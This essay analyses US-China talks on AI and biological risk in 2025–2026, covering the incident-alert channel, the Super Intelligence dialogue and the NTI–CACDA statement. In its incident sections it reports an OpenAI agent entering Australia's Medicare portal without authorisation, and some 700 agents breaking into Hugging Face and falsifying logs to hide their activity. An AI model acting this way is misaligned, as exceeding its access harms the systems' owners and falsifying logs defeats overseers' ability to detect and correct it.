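A useful report on an AI accident would explain which safeguard failed and how, but the government receiving it could use those details to attack similar systems or judge how advanced the model was. Leaving details out would be safer but might look like concealment. China's failure to supply data on early COVID-19 cases shows that this impression can last.

China and the United States already treat some biological data as a security matter. China restricts foreign access to its citizens' genetic material and data. Since April 2025, NIH has barred institutions in China and other countries of concern from its controlled-access databases of volunteers' genetic and health information. Each rule may be sensible by itself, but together they leave scientists with less shared evidence when they need to investigate an outbreak.

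#### Scientists who avoid contact

From 2018 to 2022 the US Justice Department ran the China Initiative to catch economic spies, but it also prosecuted academics for failing to disclose Chinese ties. Several of these cases collapsed. In a survey of about 1,300 American academics of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as researchers in the United States and 61% had thought of leaving. The figures may overstate the fear because respondents chose whether to answer, but these researchers are the people best able to work with both countries.

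Public discussion can attract the same suspicion. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on the dangers of AI with four experts, including Zeng Yi and Xue Lan from Beijing. Xue, who advises China's government, called for "safe zones" of cooperation. The Bitcoin Policy Institute described the panel as the culmination of an influence campaign, and Sam Lyman, who wrote its report, called the event "such an obvious psyop". Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution replied that American and Chinese experts had held such talks before on other pressing subjects (WIRED's *China Didn’t Make Americans Hate Data Centers* (2026)).

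Americans should know about Xue's official role when they judge what he says. But Lyman's own report accepts that the United States and China may one day have to negotiate on AI safety. They could hardly prepare for that if Americans treated every talk by a Chinese expert in Washington as an influence operation.

The legal risk may also be growing. *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents* (Klippenstein, 2026) reported that the Justice Department had warned people to notify the government if their public activity furthered a foreign power's "goals". Klippenstein is an opinionated independent journalist, and he may be reading the warning more broadly than the department intended. If officials applied such a broad test, an American who campaigned for a treaty that China also wanted might fear prosecution.

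#### Defensive research that looks offensive

Graham and colleagues describe an article in which Al Mauroni and Glenn Cross admit that public sources do not prove China has an active offensive biological weapons programme. Mauroni and Cross still want the United States to assume that China could use limited biological attacks in a regional war, because it could use its civilian research to prepare them. A cautious military planner might well agree, but a Chinese planner could make the same assumption about American laboratories. Each country's preparations would then seem to confirm the other's fears, because a laboratory that develops vaccines against a likely weapon has to study the weapon.

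Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, wrote in 2000 that the United States had used double agents around 1970 to persuade Moscow that it was secretly continuing the biological weapons programme President Nixon had ended. Historians have not established how much the deception influenced Soviet decisions, but several former Soviet officials said they had never believed Nixon. If Garthoff is right, an influence operation helped to undermine the Biological Weapons Convention from the start.

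### Can rivals limit covert conduct?

In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" hacking to steal business secrets for its companies. The promise did not cover spying for national security, which neither government intended to give up. The two countries also set up regular ministerial meetings and a hotline for complaints. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before and was threatening sanctions.

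FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen by about 90% in two years, but the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, public exposure of the hackers and American pressure. The remaining hackers may have become better at hiding.

The promise did not last. By late 2018 American officials were saying China had broken it, and in December prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing business data for a hacking group linked to the Ministry of State Security. China denied the allegations. The two countries were by then in a trade war, so China had less to gain from restraint and the United States had already imposed many of the penalties it might once have threatened.

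A more encouraging case dates from the 1980s, when Soviet intelligence spread a story that the US Army had created the AIDS virus at Fort Detrick, which China later blamed for COVID-19. In 1987 American officials refused to expand joint research on AIDS while the campaign continued. That October senior Soviet scientists publicly disowned the story, and Soviet media largely dropped it. The campaign had run alongside negotiations on intermediate-range missiles for years before the two governments signed their treaty that December.

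Both cases suggest that rivals can restrain a particular kind of covert conduct if the victim can detect it and has something to withhold. A general promise not to influence each other's politics would be much harder to keep, because the two governments would disagree about where persuasion becomes interference. Even a narrow ban on fake accounts would be hard to enforce. In 2026, OpenAI traced a campaign to a company that apparently worked for provincial officials. Beijing could deny that it had "knowingly" supported such a company, and Washington would struggle to prove otherwise.

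## What have the two governments agreed so far?

American and Chinese officials have kept talking about AI despite these accusations. By the end of November 2026, they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. They had not published any rule limiting what either country may build or do.

### From Geneva to Washington

The two governments held their first official talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American technology restrictions. The delegations issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office, although the two presidents made their Lima statement on nuclear weapons in November 2024.

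The two governments discussed AI again during Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing in May 2026. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said afterwards that Trump and Xi had held "constructive exchanges" on AI. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that a formal dialogue would follow. Asia Times (2026) expected the risks of the most advanced models and the protection of intellectual property to top the agenda when Xi visited Washington in September. Chinese commentators claimed that the Trump administration had asked for the talks because it feared losing the AI race.

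Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, met Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, a few days before the summit, and proposed an alert system for AI incidents. The talks left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026), and Beijing did not at first say whether it accepted the proposal. The next day Bessent told an American broadcaster that both sides had agreed to open an "incident line", as 凤凰网's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026) reported.

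China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the two countries had held a "first dialogue on AI", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry meant the first under the two countries' trade consultations, then in their eighth round. Bessent and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier who handles trade, therefore also lead the AI talks. They meet often, unlike the Geneva delegations. But a serious trade dispute could now stop the AI talks as well, even if neither side raises the subject of chips in them.

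### What did each government announce after the summit?

The White House published a fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) quotes its main passages on AI. China published its own statement a day later, which Reuters covered. Guo added to that statement on 28 September, and The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reports his remarks.

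| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China valued Washington's use of it |
| Purpose | To "exchange views on risks and benefits" | "Global AI for good and for all" |
| Wider governance | No "drift toward global governance", as Trump's science adviser put it | A central role for the UN |
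| Incident channel | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | No mention in Guo's remarks |

The difference over the name could make a joint text ambiguous. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but most specialists use it for a future system far more capable than people. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether an "SI incident" includes a mistake by an ordinary AI program.

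Neither government has published a definition of an incident. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), it is also unclear what kinds of notice they would give each other. The original American proposal covered only incidents that threaten national security. The governments have also not announced who would answer a call, how soon a warning must follow an incident, or whether the country receiving it must reply.

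Bessent said later sessions could discuss how to respond to critical threats, including uncontrollable AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves). He also mentioned the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. The official dialogue could therefore cover biology, but there is no sign yet that the two sides have discussed it in detail.

### What happened in November?

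Bessent gave a fuller account in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. Testing may be one of the easier subjects to agree on, because governments could compare methods without showing each other a model. Bessent described the incident channel as agreed, but VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) notes that he did not say whether it was working.

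Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Chinese account also included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. The United States had not published its own account when NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* appeared.

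American officials made larger claims the next day. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details or date. In September he had been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. On the day of Trump's remarks, Bessent announced the understanding on human involvement in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

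These claims are weak evidence of an agreement, because only one side has made them, and only in spoken remarks. Xi's published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not mention weapons. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must be left to humans.

The White House had promised another exchange in the new dialogue by November. Officials may count the Shenzhen meeting as that exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. But the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), reported that the two sides had confirmed a separate session for the 27th and had worked on its agenda online and in person. At the end of November it was still unclear whether that session had taken place or what it had covered.

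### What would a working incident channel need?

A telephone line would be relatively easy to set up, but Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents at home. Existing laws only partly require this. Since January 2026 California has required developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But the law's definition of such incidents mostly covers death, injury or catastrophic risk, and the reports go to a state emergency office instead of the federal government. Since November 2025 China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. That rule would cover a Chinese hospital that found an intruder in its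 computers, but probably not a Chinese company whose agent had broken into a hospital abroad.

The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for reporting incidents to each other. Triolo thinks one likely trigger is an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's trigger would produce earlier and many more warnings, and officials who receive one every week may stop reading them carefully. Two levels might work better, with technical staff exchanging routine notices and senior officials hearing only about serious cases. Melanie Sisson of Brookings says an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both countries' leaders.

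The channel also needs technical staff who can understand the notices. A Treasury official can negotiate the channel but could hardly judge in an emergency whether a runaway agent was still active. Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work in existing AI safety institutes or in new regulatory bodies. The American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that tests models. China's nearest equivalent is a network of research institutions with no power to give companies orders.

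Triolo expects how long the channel lasts to depend on how well the two sides protect sensitive information. A first notice could state just which system an agent had entered, when, whether the activity was continuing and whether any government had ordered it. The technical explanation could wait until engineers had repaired the weakness. The governments could also promise not to publish each other's notices, although this would be hard to keep to if a newspaper learned of the incident first.

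### The Australian Medicare case

A recent incident in Australia shows where such a channel would and would not have helped. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI did not discover this until August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access.

Suppose the portal had belonged to a Chinese health authority and everything else had happened on the same dates.

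| Step | Days after access | Would a US-China channel have helped? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent gains access | 0 | No |
| OpenAI discovers the access | 44 to 74 | No, but better monitoring would have |
| OpenAI reports it to a government | 84 | No, but a domestic duty to report would have |
| Washington warns Beijing | 84 or more | Yes |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew anything had happened. Another 10 to 40 days passed between the discovery and the report. A law requiring companies to report within 24 hours of discovery would have brought the notice forward to between day 45 and day 75. A direct line between the two capitals could not have saved any of that time, because the US government would have had nothing to pass on.

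In the last step, the channel could have delivered the warning within hours and from an official source. The American government could also have said that nobody had ordered the intrusion. Chinese officials might not have believed it, but they would have had more reason to if the warning had reached them before they found the intruder.

The victim of an attack may also learn of it before the developer whose agents are responsible. In July, according to VOA, about 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's report, the company discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have known about the attack for four days before the American developer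 knew that it was the probable source. A channel would be most valuable in those four days, because Chinese officials could ask Washington about the attack before deciding how to respond. At first, Washington could honestly have answered only that it did not know, and it would then have needed the power to make American companies check their systems.

Whether the Medicare case would be reportable depends on which proposed threshold is used. Triolo's would clearly cover it. Chan's would cover it only if the access had caused serious harm, and the American proposal only if officials judged it a threat to national security. The two governments could therefore both promise to report "serious incidents" and still disagree about whether a case like this one counts.

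### What did the NTI and CACDA statement agree on?

American and Chinese experts have gone further on biology than their governments. In February 2026, NTI and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) published a joint statement from their Track II talks. Jaime Yassif signed it for NTI and Dai Huaicheng for CACDA.

Besides mandatory DNA screening and the priority on non-state actors, the statement contains five other calls to the international community. NTI and CACDA want governments to assess new biological risks jointly, including those from AI. They want investment in technical safeguards for AI models used in biology, but don't specify what the safeguards should do. They want experts from different countries to develop common standards for overseeing dual-use research, which could "serve as a reference for effective governmental decision-making". They also call for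 national and international rules on mirror life and for continued training of young specialists.

The wording is firmest on mirror life. The two organisations agree that such organisms "should never be created", with no exception for research. This is a relatively easy promise, since nobody has made a mirror organism and no industry depends on one. The statement does not mention subjects that divide the two governments, such as inspections, export controls, open-weight models and the Biological Weapons Convention. It refers to gain-of-function research only indirectly, through the standards for dual-use work.

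A Track II text cannot commit either government to anything. NTI and CACDA cannot pass a screening law, pay for joint research or let inspectors into a laboratory. If Chinese suppliers stopped screening, China would not have broken the statement. The statement sets no deadlines and makes no agency responsible for carrying it out.

The joint statement by CACDA and NTI can still show officials which wording experts from both countries will accept, and let them borrow it without proposing it to a rival themselves. The experts' dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University had done this for the Lima statement. CACDA is formally non-governmental but has close ties to China's foreign ministry, so it would probably not have signed a text that the ministry strongly opposed. NTI is an independent American charity, so its signature is weak evidence of what the White House would accept. Bessent's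 interest in keeping biological weapons from non-state actors is better evidence, and it matches the joint statement's first priority.

### Have the two governments reached the limit?

Chris McGuire, the former National Security Council official who thinks the narrow gap in AI makes agreement harder, believes the September results may already be close to the most the relationship allows. He still thinks the dialogue is useful for building confidence. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University calls a conversation about risks "the low-hanging fruit", and Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones (VOA).

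The November meeting supports McGuire in some respects. The United States tightened its chip rules three days beforehand, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Zhu Feng of Nanjing University called the meeting the friendliest of the year but told NDTV that it would not change America's choice to compete with China. Much also depends on Trump and Xi personally. Trump, who has two years left in office, told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

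However, the two presidents added subjects to their talks in Shenzhen, if the American accounts are right. McGuire's limit therefore seems to apply more to what they will put in writing than to what they will discuss. They are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. If they produce a written text on guardrails there, it would count against his view.

The more ambitious alternative is for governments to report AI incidents the way they report disease outbreaks, with common criteria and a 24-hour deadline. If they adapted the health regulations' criteria to AI, the Medicare case would probably qualify for reporting even if the access harmed nobody, because it was unexpected and crossed a border. Such a system would also have warned Australia, which was the country affected but is not part of the US-China channel.

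There are strong reasons to create such a system, but the politics are difficult. Countries report outbreaks to the World Health Organization, but AI has no equivalent body. The Trump administration has left the WHO and would probably see a similar body for AI as part of the drift toward global governance that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned against. A reporting deadline would not guarantee honesty, as China's slow reporting of COVID-19 showed.

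Governments could adopt the criteria and the deadline without creating the body. Each could require its own companies to report a qualifying incident within a day of discovering it, and promise to warn any affected country. Kratsios's objection would be weaker against a duty each country wrote into its own law, and China could accept such a duty without giving up its preference for the UN. Neither government has proposed this. The United States would first have to pass a federal reporting law, which would be useful even if China did nothing.
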